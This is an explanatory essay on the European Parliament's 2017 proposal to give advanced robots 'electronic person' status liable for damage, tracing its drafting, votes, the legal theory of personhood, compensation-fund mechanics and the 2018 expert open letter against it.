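# The European Parliament's 2017 "electronic person" proposal and the experts who opposed it

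## What the Parliament asked for in 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union, adopted a resolution titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Most of it concerns drones, data protection, surgical training, insurance and a code of conduct for engineers, but it became famous for paragraph 59(f). There, members asked the European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, to consider whether robots should have their own legal status "in the long run", with at least the most advanced autonomous ones becoming "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". A robot that injured someone would then owe the compensation itself. More than 150 experts opposed this proposal in an open letter fourteen months later.

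In paragraph 59, the Parliament listed six options and asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" their implications when it assessed the impact of a future law. The first five concern insurance and money set aside for victims: compulsory cover, a compensation fund, limited liability for people who pay into the fund or insure jointly, the choice between one general fund and several, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth is the electronic person. In an annex on what the new law should contain, members recommended compulsory insurance and a fund but did not mention electronic persons.

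The resolution also could not have changed the law. The EU treaties reserve the power to propose legislation almost entirely to the Commission, though Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a majority of all the Parliament's members ask the Commission for a proposal. The Parliament's press office noted on the day of the vote that the Commission could refuse but would have to give its reasons. If the Commission had agreed, the Parliament and the national ministers in the Council would still have had to pass a directive, and each member state would then have had to write it into national law.

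### Persons, natural and legal

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name, such as a company. If a delivery firm's van hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the firm, but the shareholders normally aren't personally liable. The resolution also relies on strict liability, a duty to pay for damage without proof that the payer was at fault. In a robot case, the victim would have to prove only the damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it.

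Fiction theory is the old view that a nonhuman legal person exists only because the law treats it as a person. Scholars usually trace it to Sinibaldo Fieschi, the canon lawyer who reigned as Pope Innocent IV from 1243 to 1254. In his commentary on church law, he wrote that a college acting as a body is treated, by a kind of pretence, as one person, and *persona ficta* (feigned person) became the term for this. The pretence let a cathedral chapter swear an oath through one representative, and because the chapter had no soul, nobody could excommunicate it. Historians dispute how much of the later theory Innocent would have recognised.

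Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German jurist of his day, gave the theory its modern form in the second volume of his *System of Modern Roman Law* (1840). He held that only individual humans are persons by nature, but that lawmakers can extend legal capacity to artificial subjects. He kept that capacity narrow. An artificial subject could own property and owe debts, but family law, for example, did not apply to it. Later in the century, Otto von Gierke argued against Savigny that a guild or a town has a life and a will of its own, so the law recognises a real person that already exists. On that view, a robot could qualify only if it were already a real person in this sense.

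The American philosopher John Dewey tried to end the dispute in a 1926 essay, *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*. He argued that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, and that debates about the inner nature of persons settle nothing. Lawyers had used fiction theory both to restrict corporations and to free them from restrictions, and had done the same with the rival theory. Dewey wanted them to look at the consequences of giving a particular body particular rights and duties.

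If fiction theory is right, a legislature that can make a company a legal person can also make a robot one, and pointing out that a robot is a machine does not refute paragraph 59(f). The theory leaves open whether the legislature should do so.

Members did not name the theory in the resolution or in the debate on the eve of the vote, but several argued about the issues it covers. The European Parliament's record of the debate has a Polish title, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat, told a critic that many kinds of company also have legal personality, and that the report plainly treated robots as machines. José Bové, a French Green, replied in effect that the law of persons had so far covered only humans and groups of humans. Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech conservative, said that European law had had two kinds of person, natural and legal,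 for two thousand years, and that adding a third would be revolutionary.

Pospíšil's history is imprecise. Roman jurists let towns and associations hold property, but they never developed a general concept of the legal person. Bové's point is harder to answer because there are people behind most legal persons, but there are exceptions. In much of Europe, a foundation is already a legal person, though it is a fund with a purpose and no members.

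### Why members thought the law fell short

The Parliament gave its reasons in the recitals, the lettered statements that open the resolution. They define autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, and describe it as "of a purely technological nature". The argument did not depend on robots being conscious or deserving anything.

The Parliament set out its argument in recitals AB to AI. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool of its maker, owner or user, which raises the questions of whether the ordinary liability rules are enough and whether robots fit any existing legal category. Those rules work where a victim can trace the harm to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. Members argued that the rules will fail where a robot makes its own decisions, because they will not identify who must pay. Contract law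 has a similar problem with machines that choose their counterparties and negotiate the terms. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive helps only victims who can prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, and a robot that learns from its own experience will behave in ways that nobody could foresee.

A care robot might leave the factory in good order, learn a faster way of moving during a year in one household, and knock a visitor down the stairs. The maker sold a sound product, the owner did nothing careless, and no programmer wrote the movement. Such cases fall into the liability gap, where existing law would make no one pay for the harm, although someone should. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian member who voted for the resolution, saw the electronic person as a remedy. In his explanation of his vote, recorded in the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica*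 (2017), he said it would help to compensate victims "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed".

This is a good argument against relying on fault alone, but it is much weaker against strict liability, which does not require anyone to have foreseen the harm. In recital AD, the members accepted that makers, owners and users could already face strict liability for what a robot does, yet two recitals later they concluded that the traditional rules could not identify who should pay. A legislature can name the payer, as it does when it requires car owners to carry insurance. In recital AH, the members also described the 1985 directive as covering only manufacturing defects, but that description is too narrow. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people may reasonably expect, so a bad design can count as a defect too.

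### From draft to resolution

The first version of the clause went further. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the centre-left S&D group, led the work for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee and published her draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 31 May 2016. Delvaux (2016) proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to pay for damage, and set no time horizon. The final version dropped the rights and kept only the duty to pay for damage. It also added "in the long run" and put "possibly" before the extension to robots that decide or deal with third parties on their own.

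That change is smaller than it looks. A robot that owes money must have some money, so it still needs at least one right, the right to hold property, unless the law lets someone else hold the money on its behalf.

In the draft, Delvaux had said the money might come from a compensation fund. The fund would mainly have covered uninsured damage, but it could also have served "various financial operations in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. A robot with such a fund could have earned and saved, much as a company does. The members cut this power but left part of the original wording in place. In the adopted text, the fund "would not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation" for uninsured damage, with no "but also" to complete the sentence.

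Members made other changes in the same direction. Delvaux had called for rules on how a machine could itself be "partly or entirely" responsible, and had asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. In the resolution, members referred instead to the liability of "various actors" and removed the list. Delvaux had also wanted strict liability as the rule, but members told the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk and deal with the harm.

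The most consequential edit was to the paragraph on sharing responsibility. Under the draft, the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". Makers and owners would have become less liable as their machines improved, and an electronic person could have taken on the liability they no longer bore. In paragraph 56 of the resolution, the European Parliament reversed the rule, so that the more autonomous the robot, and the longer its training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be". Members added that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

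The electronic person appears three paragraphs after a statement that rules it out for the time being. Paragraph 56 also conflicts with the recitals, because it makes the trainer more responsible as a robot becomes more autonomous, while according to the recitals greater autonomy makes it harder to attribute harm to any human. Members did not specify who counts as the trainer. It could be the manufacturer or the household whose habits the robot has learned.

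### The votes and the Commission's reply

The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Silicon Republic, a technology news site. Its reporter wrongly quoted the "specific rights and obligations" as if they were still in the text. Gènéthique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics site hostile to the idea, cites a compromise amendment of the same day that deferred electronic-person status to the longer term. The committee's report of 27 January already had clause (f) in its final wording, followed by a seventh option that would let consumers collectively claim compensation from manufacturers. The adopted resolution omits that seventh option, so the electronic person comes last in its list.

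Published figures for the plenary vote conflict. The European Parliament's press release, Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) and Insurance Journal (2017) all give 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. But the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its online database of procedures, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The first count is very probably the vote on the whole resolution. The second totals 609 votes rather than 604, so it looks like the tally of another roll call on the same text that somebody copied into the summary by mistake.

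A third count relates to the electronic person. Gènéthique's *Delvaux report adopted* gives the vote on the report as 313 to 285, with 20 abstentions. That cannot be the vote on the report, because a request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members, which was 376 in the 751-seat Parliament.

The figure would, however, fit a separate vote on paragraph 59(f), and there probably was one. Parltrack, a site that collects the Parliament's voting records, lists a roll call on two identical amendments marked as deletions, between the votes on paragraph 44 and those on the annex. In the debate, Arne Gericke, a German member of the conservative ECR group, called legal personality for robots a "bioethical no-go" and asked for support for his group's amendments. The last of these has the same number as one of the two in the roll call. Marijana Petir, a Croatian member of the centre-right PPE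 group, also tabled amendments, because she thought the status would release producers and owners from responsibility.

The breakdown on Parltrack is consistent with this. French and German Greens, Polish conservatives and the French far right voted for deletion, as did all seven Czech members of the PPE, two of whom had objected to the status in the debate. German Social Democrats voted against deletion by 21 to 2. The clause stayed in, by a narrow margin if the count was 313 to 285. Members also voted separately on recitals AB, AC and AF, and kept all three.

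Delvaux was nevertheless bitter about the result. According to Agence Europe, she complained that a coalition of the right had refused an open debate. Members had removed her call to discuss a general basic income for people who lose work to machines.

The day before the vote, Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, told the European Parliament that several EU laws already applied to robots, that the Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems, and that it was evaluating the Product Liability Directive with new technologies in mind. He said Parliament's ideas would need wider consultation and study before anyone could draw conclusions about legislation. He did not mention electronic persons. The Commission replied formally in May 2017, in a document Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. It proposed no directive on robot liability that year. It continued its consultation and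 evaluation, and later referred the liability question to a group of experts, who reported in 2019.

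## The case for making the robot itself liable

The argument for the electronic person is about getting victims paid. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. Some robots will cause harm that no human could have foreseen or prevented, so nobody will be at fault.
2. The victims should receive compensation anyway.
3. The law already treats companies as persons because this is useful, and nobody has to believe that a company thinks or feels.
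4. So the law can also treat a robot as a person that owes compensation, without taking a view on whether the robot thinks or feels.

Supporters defended different parts of this case. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian member who wanted the status for cases where no human is fully responsible, cared mainly about compensation. In the European Parliament's record of his speech, he described electronic personality as a possible part of a compulsory insurance scheme, so he wasn't asking victims to rely on the status alone.

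The clearest comparison with companies comes from Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, quoted in a Politico article the week of the experts' open letter (Delcker, 2018, *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*). She thought that making the manufacturer or the owner pay would stop working once robots became fully autonomous, and she wanted the EU to give robots some kind of legal personality "like companies have". "This doesn't mean the robot is self-conscious, or can marry another robot," she said.

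As it stands, the argument shows only that the law can do this. To show that it should, supporters also need to show that victims do better with a robot as the debtor than with a human or a company that pays regardless of fault. (Whether the liability gap exists at all is a separate dispute, which the Commission's experts took up in 2019.)

The best reply is that victims need someone to sue. Banteka (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, writes that when a self-driving car injures or kills someone, it is legally unclear whom to sue. She notes that many scholars would hold the AI itself liable as the direct source of the harm. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, reports the related argument that a victim would deal with one party instead of a long chain of developers and sellers around the world. On this view, the status increases liability. Having one party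 to deal with would help victims, but a law that named the owner or a single insurer as the payer would also achieve this.

Companies are useful partly because shareholders normally risk only what they invest, and some supporters wanted similar protection for those who make and own robots. In June 2016, about three weeks after Mady Delvaux published her draft, an article from the Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, suggested that AI systems might eventually need a "separate legal existence, with a corporation-like limitation of liability" for their designers, manufacturers and owners. The stated aim was to unlock the full potential of AI, which is a reason to protect developers but can conflict with paying victims in full.

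### What fiction theory adds

Fiction theory answers the objection that a robot isn't really a person, but it gives no reason to create the status. Solum (1992) recounts in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* that the American jurist John Chipman Gray held that calling something a person is a fiction unless it has intelligence and will. Gray knew that the law had sometimes given duties to objects, and that courts in shipping cases could find a ship "guilty". Yet he asked what the point was of imposing a duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it.

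In a footnote, the American law professor Lawrence Solum imagined a law that made a tree liable for the damage when one of its branches fell. The tree would learn nothing, but a human would have a reason to have it trimmed. This works only if that human loses money when the tree is held liable. In the same way, a robot's liability would make its owner more careful only if the owner's money were at stake, for example through insurance premiums that rise after an accident.

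American judges are unlikely to create such a status on their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for extending this kind of personhood. Supporters in the US would probably need legislation, which is also what the European Parliament had in mind.

### Solum's artificial trustee

Solum had worked through much of the argument 25 years before the resolution. He asked whether a computer program could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. In his scenario, the program starts by placing trades and paying beneficiaries under a human trustee. People then find that trusts generally do worse when the human overrules the program. Eventually, someone setting up a trust leaves the human out, perhaps to save a trustee's fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle.

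One objection was that the program couldn't cover losses from careless investing, since it would have no assets of its own. Solum replied that it could buy insurance, which might cost less than a human trustee's. The program could then in effect bear both the duty of care and the liability for breaching it. Similarly, the Parliament's electronic person could pay only if somebody had arranged the money beforehand.

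Punishment was a harder problem because insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing and nobody can jail a program. Solum thought this mattered little if the purpose of punishment is deterrence and the program is incapable of stealing, but he doubted that it made sense to say such a program deserves punishment. He also pointed out that the law punishes companies despite similar difficulties. Paragraph 59(f) largely avoids the problem because it is about compensation.

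Solum wrote that no existing program justified serious judicial inquiry into the question, and he distinguished legal personhood from moral rights. He noted that American companies have a constitutional right to free speech, but that this doesn't imply an equivalent moral right. He also found that under American law, anyone who may run a simple trust may run the most complicated one, so a program that could handle only simple trusts wouldn't qualify as a trustee.

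### Statuses short of full personhood

German law has a more flexible category, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. A company still being incorporated, for example, can enter into the sales and employment contracts it needs to get started, but it can't do anything that requires formal registration. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer (2019) proposed partial legal capacity for autonomous systems.

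Schirmer preferred partial capacity because it avoided what he called the "humanization trap". The law presumes that a person can hold rights in general, so if robots became persons, lawmakers would have to justify every right they withheld, including worker protection and constitutional rights. With partial capacity, they would instead have to justify each right they added. Schirmer regarded today's systems as sophisticated servants. A self-driving car drives to take its passenger somewhere, and a trading program trades on someone else's account. They therefore need only the capacities a servant needs, such as the capacity to conclude a contract on someone's behalf.

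The trap may be less dangerous than he feared, since legislatures have had no trouble denying companies the right to marry. But the free-speech rights of American companies are some evidence that a legal status created for practical reasons can lead to other rights later.

Teubner (2018), in *Digital Personhood?*, also rejected full personhood. He matched a limited status to each of three risks:

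- Where a program makes its own unpredictable decisions, it would have limited legal capacity as a representative. It could conclude contracts for a company, and its misbehaviour would count as a breach of duty for which the company must answer.
- Where humans and machines work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions, the law would treat them as one association, which would itself be the party to the contract.
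- Where many programs interact and nobody can identify the actor or the cause, the law would define a "risk pool" and make the pool liable.

When a robot acts as a company's representative, the company is liable for the robot's mistakes and the robot itself pays nothing. If a nursing company's care robot injures a patient, for example, the patient doesn't have to find an employee who made a mistake. This is better for the patient than paragraph 59(f), since the company is much more likely than the robot to have money.

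Mocanu argues that partial capacity makes sense only if personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties that the law can assign one at a time. She would go further and let legal personhood come in degrees. On that approach, a legislature would do better to ask which rights and duties a given kind of robot needs than to ask whether a robot is a person.

In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022), the Italian legal scholars Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo distinguish arguments based on what a robot is from arguments based on what a legal status would achieve. They find nothing in today's robots that requires the law to treat them as persons, because humans set the goal even when a robot chooses how to reach it. In their view, a legislature could still create a narrow status for a particular class of machines if doing so would simplify legal dealings, make the machine and its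 backers traceable, or keep certain assets separate. Their example is trading software on capital markets, where registration would show what the software may do and whom it represents.

They are less impressed by personhood as a way of compensating victims, arguing that it would mainly cap liability. Unless the robot earned money, a human or a company would have to supply its capital, so the same party might bear the cost as under existing product liability law. If the robot charged a fee, its users would pay. Insurance, a simple limit on damages or a no-fault fund could serve the same purpose.

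### The fund, the register and a worked example

The other clauses of paragraph 59 deal with where the money for compensation would come from. Under clause (a), producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do. Car insurance covers human mistakes, but in paragraph 57 the European Parliament wanted robot insurance to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Clause (b) adds a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers.

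Under clause (c), a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into the fund, or who buys insurance jointly with the others, could get limited liability in return. Under clause (d), the Commission would decide whether to have one general fund or one for each category of robot, and whether contributors pay once when the robot goes on the market or keep paying throughout its working life.

Clause (e) would link each robot to its fund through a registration number in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the kind of fund it had, the limits on its liability for property damage, and the names and functions of the contributors. A supplier could check the entry and decide not to sign a contract with a purchasing robot, but a pedestrian would have no chance to check it before a delivery robot hit her.

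None of these five clauses requires the robot to be a person, because humans and companies could be the only ones liable under them. Clause (f) would make the robot liable too.

Suppose an uninsured warehouse robot has a fund of €100,000. It starts a fire that destroys €250,000 of a neighbour's stock and causes a passer-by €80,000 of personal injury. Delvaux's draft for the European Parliament limited property claims to the amount in the fund but set no limit on claims for other damage. The passer-by can therefore claim the whole €80,000, while the neighbour can get at most €100,000. The neighbour will get less if the passer-by draws on the fund first, and Delvaux proposed no rule for the order of payment.

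| Who draws on the fund first | Neighbour receives | Passer-by receives from the fund | Contributors pay the passer-by | Neighbour's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | €100,000 | €0 | €80,000 | €150,000 |
| The passer-by | €20,000 | €80,000 | €0 | €230,000 |
| Both, in proportion to their claims | €75,758 | €24,242 | €55,758 | €174,242 |

These figures depend on the contributors paying any injury compensation the fund can't cover, which is the natural reading of a cap that protects them only against property claims. They also depend on the whole €100,000 being available for this one fire, but if a fund served a whole category of robots, other victims might have claims on it too.

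In the resolution, members kept limited liability for contributors but removed the words that confined it to property damage and the words that set it at the size of the fund. If the limit were still €100,000 but covered every kind of damage, the neighbour and the passer-by would lose €230,000 between them. Members probably didn't intend that, since they wrote in paragraph 52 that a future law should not restrict damages for anything other than property "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent", and clause (e) still mentions limits only for property damage. But a manufacturer's lawyer could argue that the limit rests on the manufacturer's payment into the fund, so the non-human agent isn't the sole ground.

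Electronic personhood makes the passer-by's compensation less certain. If the robot alone owes the €80,000 and the neighbour has already emptied the fund, the passer-by is entitled to full compensation from a debtor with no money. Members neither decided whether the owner or the manufacturer would then have to pay nor set a minimum size for the fund. Delvaux's draft had allowed the robot's earnings to top it up. Members cut that passage, but Delcker found advocates in 2018 still describing an insurance scheme that could draw on a robot's accumulated wealth.

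### Would victims be satisfied?

Some scholars think victims want more than money. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, argues that punishing developers and users may not give people the satisfaction and restored confidence that punishing the AI itself would.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about harm caused in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under human supervision or completely autonomously. Participants rated how responsible and aware the agent was and how much punishment it deserved, on four-point scales that evidently ran from 0 to 3. They gave the same ratings for others whom existing law might hold liable, such as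 the manufacturer.

Participants rated machines 1.42 on average for punishment and 1.48 for responsibility, compared with 2.41 and 2.34 for humans. They therefore wanted to punish machines to a fair degree, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.54, against 1.92 for humans). They gave fully autonomous agents somewhat more blame and punishment than supervised ones, and whether the machine was a robot or a program made little difference.

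The participants who judged machines had also used five-point scales, with zero as neutral, to rate what they thought punishment would achieve. On average, they did not expect punishment to deliver retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), although they thought machines could learn from their mistakes (+0.55). They opposed giving machines physical independence (−0.55) and, even more strongly, letting them hold assets (−0.96). Lima and colleagues found similar results in a demographically representative sample of 244 people.

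This only weakly supports the claim that victims would be satisfied. Many people want to punish the machine, but on average they don't expect the punishment to give them retribution, which is the kind of satisfaction at issue. The evidence is also indirect, because the participants were American onlookers judging short stories, and the researchers didn't ask whether €80,000 would feel different coming from a robot's fund than from its manufacturer.

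The result on assets matters more for paragraph 59(f), because an electronic person that can't hold assets can't pay anyone. Participants also blamed the manufacturers and the other people and companies involved. Lima and colleagues concluded that sharing liability among everyone who deploys a system would fit public opinion better than making the machine solely liable.

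## The open letter and the case against

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, opposed the electronic person before the Parliament voted on it. The Legal Affairs Committee commissioned her to assess Mady Delvaux's draft, and she called the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate" in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016). Members adopted a narrower version anyway. In March 2018, while the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, she wrote an open letter asking it not to create electronic persons. She appealed for signatures in *AI and Robotics* (Nevejans, 2018), warning that the strategy might include legal personality for robots. She modelled the letter on one of Elon Musk's, probably the 2017 letter to the UN about autonomous weapons.

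Delcker reported on 11 April 2018 that the letter had 156 signatories from 14 European countries. Hansens (2018) reported 162 two days later in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) reported 257 as of 8 June. The signatories included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. Gizmodo names Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, signed through its president and invited others to sign. People could add their names on a website, subject to moderation, so the later totals are weak evidence of how many specialists in liability law agreed.

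The signatories objected to paragraph 59(f), but they still called for European rules that would protect users and third parties while encouraging innovation. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* includes a translation of the full letter.

### Did the Parliament overrate robots?

The signatories argue that the case for electronic persons rests on the mistaken belief that nobody could prove liability for damage done by an autonomous robot. They attribute this belief to "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of advanced robots, a shallow understanding of how they learn and how unpredictable they are, and ideas taken from science fiction and sensational news.

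Sharkey's example was Sophia, a humanoid robot that had received Saudi citizenship and opened the Munich Security Conference. He told Delcker that lawmakers "see this and they believe it, because they're not engineers". Avila Negri writes in *Robot as Legal Person* that Sophia follows a simple algorithm and that most of its statements come from a prepared text.

This is a little unfair to the resolution, in which members put the electronic person off to "the long run". The point about unpredictability is stronger. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who hadn't signed, told Gizmodo that cats make autonomous decisions too, but the law doesn't hold them responsible. Avila Negri adds that people who can't predict everything a robot will do can still predict some of the risks of using it. The maker of a care robot may not foresee the movement that knocks a visitor down the stairs, but it can foresee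 that some of its robots will knock some people down, and it can insure against that. This argument doesn't depend on robots being simple, so it still applies as the technology improves.

On proof, the letter is more confident than the study that Nevejans had written two years earlier. There she accepted that the cause of damage may be harder to establish, especially when a robot learns by itself, and that whole chapters of liability law might need rethinking. Her answer was to look for the responsible party case by case:

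- If the robot runs open-source software, the person who programmed the harmful application should normally pay.
- If the fault lies in the design or production, such as an error in an algorithm, the designer or producer should pay.
- If the damage happens during use or while the robot is still learning, the user or owner should pay.

So liability is often provable, but a victim may still have to work out which of these cases applies, and that can be expensive.

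### Would robots get human rights?

The signatories then considered three existing models for the new status and rejected each. If lawmakers modelled it on natural persons, they wrote, "the robot would then hold human rights", such as rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. They thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

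The signatories used the argument even though it fits the adopted text less well than Delvaux's draft, which gave electronic persons rights as well as duties. In 2016 Nevejans had asked whether such rights could let an agricultural robot demand leave, a care robot demand a salary before looking after an elderly person, or a robot in a hostile environment refuse to cross a dangerous zone.

The best reply is that a legislature can grant legal status in parts, as Schirmer proposed. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations was an international legal person, but that this didn't make it a state or give it a state's rights. A robot could likewise have only a duty to pay and the right to hold the money.

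James Hughes, a sociologist who thinks future robots may deserve rights, told Gizmodo that the signatories' argument was circular: "Granting a robot human rights would violate human rights." A signatory writing on the RENFORCE Blog suggested that they may have meant that robots' rights would restrict people's rights. Hughes also argued, however, that all rights sometimes conflict with other people's rights. I find it hard to see which human right a robot would violate by having insurance and a bank account. Schirmer raises the more serious worry that once robots are persons, lawmakers may have to justify every right they withhold.

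### Does a legal person need humans behind it?

The company is a better model for the electronic person, but the signatories objected that this model implies "human persons behind the legal person to represent and direct it", and that "this is not the case for a robot".

Nearly all companies do act through people. A company signs contracts and defends lawsuits through its directors. Even a foundation has a board. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the statute provides for two people to act in its name.

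But the river also shows that the law can create legal persons unlike the existing ones. The river had no representatives until the legislature provided for them. A legislature could do the same for a robot, for example by making its owner name someone to receive claims and appear in court. Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it, so she may have had something similar in mind. *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo, 2018) also mentions a scholarly argument that AI systems could "inhabit" a company under existing law and so gain some of the effects of legal personality.

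The signatories' argument that liability can be proved depends on there being humans behind the robot, but they reject the company model because they say there are none. They could reply that makers and owners are behind the robot as possible causes of the damage, not as its representatives. That would be consistent, but appointing a representative would then answer their objection to the company model.

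In her 2016 study, Nevejans gave a fuller version of the argument. She wrote that the personality of a legal person rests "on legal fiction", and that without a human to represent it a legal person is "a mere empty shell". She then set out a dilemma:

1. Either a human is the real legal actor behind the robot, or the robot itself is.
2. If a human is, the electronic person is an elaborate construction that achieves nothing.
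3. If the robot is, the law is treating a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own as an independent legal actor, which she thought impossible at the time and probably for a long time to come.

The second step needs more support. A company also has humans behind it, yet it is very useful, mainly because it keeps its assets and debts separate from theirs. To show that an electronic person would be pointless, Nevejans needed to show that something else would work better. She argued briefly that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively. That's a good argument, but it doesn't depend on the nature of legal persons. The third step depends on what machines can do and on whether a legal actor needs a mind, so it can't show that a legislature lacks the power to make a robot owe money.

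Nevejans and the supporters therefore both see a company's legal personality as a device that the law creates. Supporters conclude that the law can create another one for robots, while Nevejans holds that the device works only when a human acts through it. Fiction theory doesn't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't specify whom the device must serve.

Nevejans cites the chapter on persons in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which has support for both sides. Hobbes thought that almost anything could be a person by fiction, including a church, a hospital or a bridge. But a bridge needs an overseer to act for it, with authority from the bridge's owner or governor. On this account, a robot could be a legal person, with a human speaking for it.

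### The trust and the models the letter leaves out

The signatories rejected the third model, the trust, because it is complex, requires specialised skills, wouldn't settle who is liable, and would still need a human trustee as a last resort.

An opponent of electronic persons can accept that a trust needs a human trustee, although Solum's artificial trustee is the obvious counterexample. In English law a trust isn't a person, and the trustee owns the property. Someone could therefore set money aside for a robot's victims, with a human or a company answerable for it, without changing the robot's legal status. The need for a human trustee is a problem only for someone who wants the robot to be answerable on its own.

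Pagallo thinks the signatories' list of models is incomplete. He points to registries, insurance and the Roman *peculium*, money or property that the head of a household granted to a slave or a son. Roman law treated slaves as things, but slaves ran businesses. Someone who traded with a slave could normally recover up to the value of the *peculium*, which protected the trader without ruining the master. A company could give a purchasing robot a fund on similar terms.

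The *peculium* is less useful for accidents because it mostly dealt with contracts, where the other party could decide whether to trade. When a slave injured someone, Roman law made the master either pay for the harm or hand over the slave. A victim today would have little use for the robot that injured her.

The signatories argued by elimination, so the models they left out matter. They ruled out three sources for a robot's legal status, but that doesn't rule out a new one, and members of the Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a "specific legal status" for robots.

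At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, described on the RENFORCE Blog, the law professor Sybe de Vries doubted that the EU had the competence to create electronic persons. The EU might rely on its power to harmonise national laws for the single market, but an entirely new civil-law regime would be difficult to introduce on that basis. His doubt has a precedent in a 2006 case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this power did not cover the European Cooperative Society, a new kind of legal person, and that the right basis was a treaty article that requires all member states to agree.

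### Could, but shouldn't

In *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, Cuddy quotes the signatories as calling the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". But their legal claims are mostly about which model of legal status a robot fits. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made the pragmatic case against the status in 2017. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, and that this personhood would be a fiction, but argued that the legislature should not do so.

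*Legal Fictions and the Essence of Robots* (Fossa, 2018) sets out the reasoning of Bryson and her co-authors. In their view, legal systems exist to serve the material interests of legal persons and to protect important moral rights, giving priority to humans. Whether to give a robot a particular right or duty therefore depends on whether doing so would serve those purposes. They thought the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits, because it is unclear how anyone could hold the robot to its duties.

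They worried about two kinds of abuse, which Pagallo quotes. People could use robots "to insulate themselves from liability", and robots could violate people's rights without anyone being able to hold them to account. A robot may have money at first, but the money can run out, and nobody can jail a robot. These worries cover both halves of Nevejans's dilemma. Any humans behind the robot can use it to avoid liability, and without them the victim has nobody else to pursue.

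Courts can sometimes deal with the first abuse by piercing the veil, which means making the people behind a legal person pay its debts. They rarely do this, and they may have no precedent for a new kind of legal person. The International Tin Council, through which governments tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, and in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the council was a separate legal person whose members did not owe its debts.

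A carefully written statute could avoid that result by making the owner or manufacturer pay whatever the robot can't. But the more reliably the statute does this, the less the robot's own liability adds.

Nevejans and Sharkey were blunter about the risk of shielding manufacturers. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Delcker quotes Nevejans as saying. Sharkey called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". The prediction that the status would shield manufacturers is reasonable, given that paragraph 59 offered limited liability to those who paid into a fund. The claim that this was the motive is weaker. Delcker reports that some manufacturers supported the status, but Sharkey's quoted remarks offer no evidence that they were behind the resolution, and several members who defended it talked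 about victims.

### What is wrong with the company analogy

Avila Negri, a Brazilian scholar of private law, objects that supporters treat the company as a model that works well. Limited liability moves some of the risk of a business onto other people. A bank can protect itself by renegotiating its terms, but people harmed by a mining disaster never agreed to the risk. Most victims of robots would be in the same position. Large businesses also divide themselves into many separate companies, so the company that owes the money may not be the one that controls the activity. A manufacturer could similarly make each of its thousands of robots a separate debtor.

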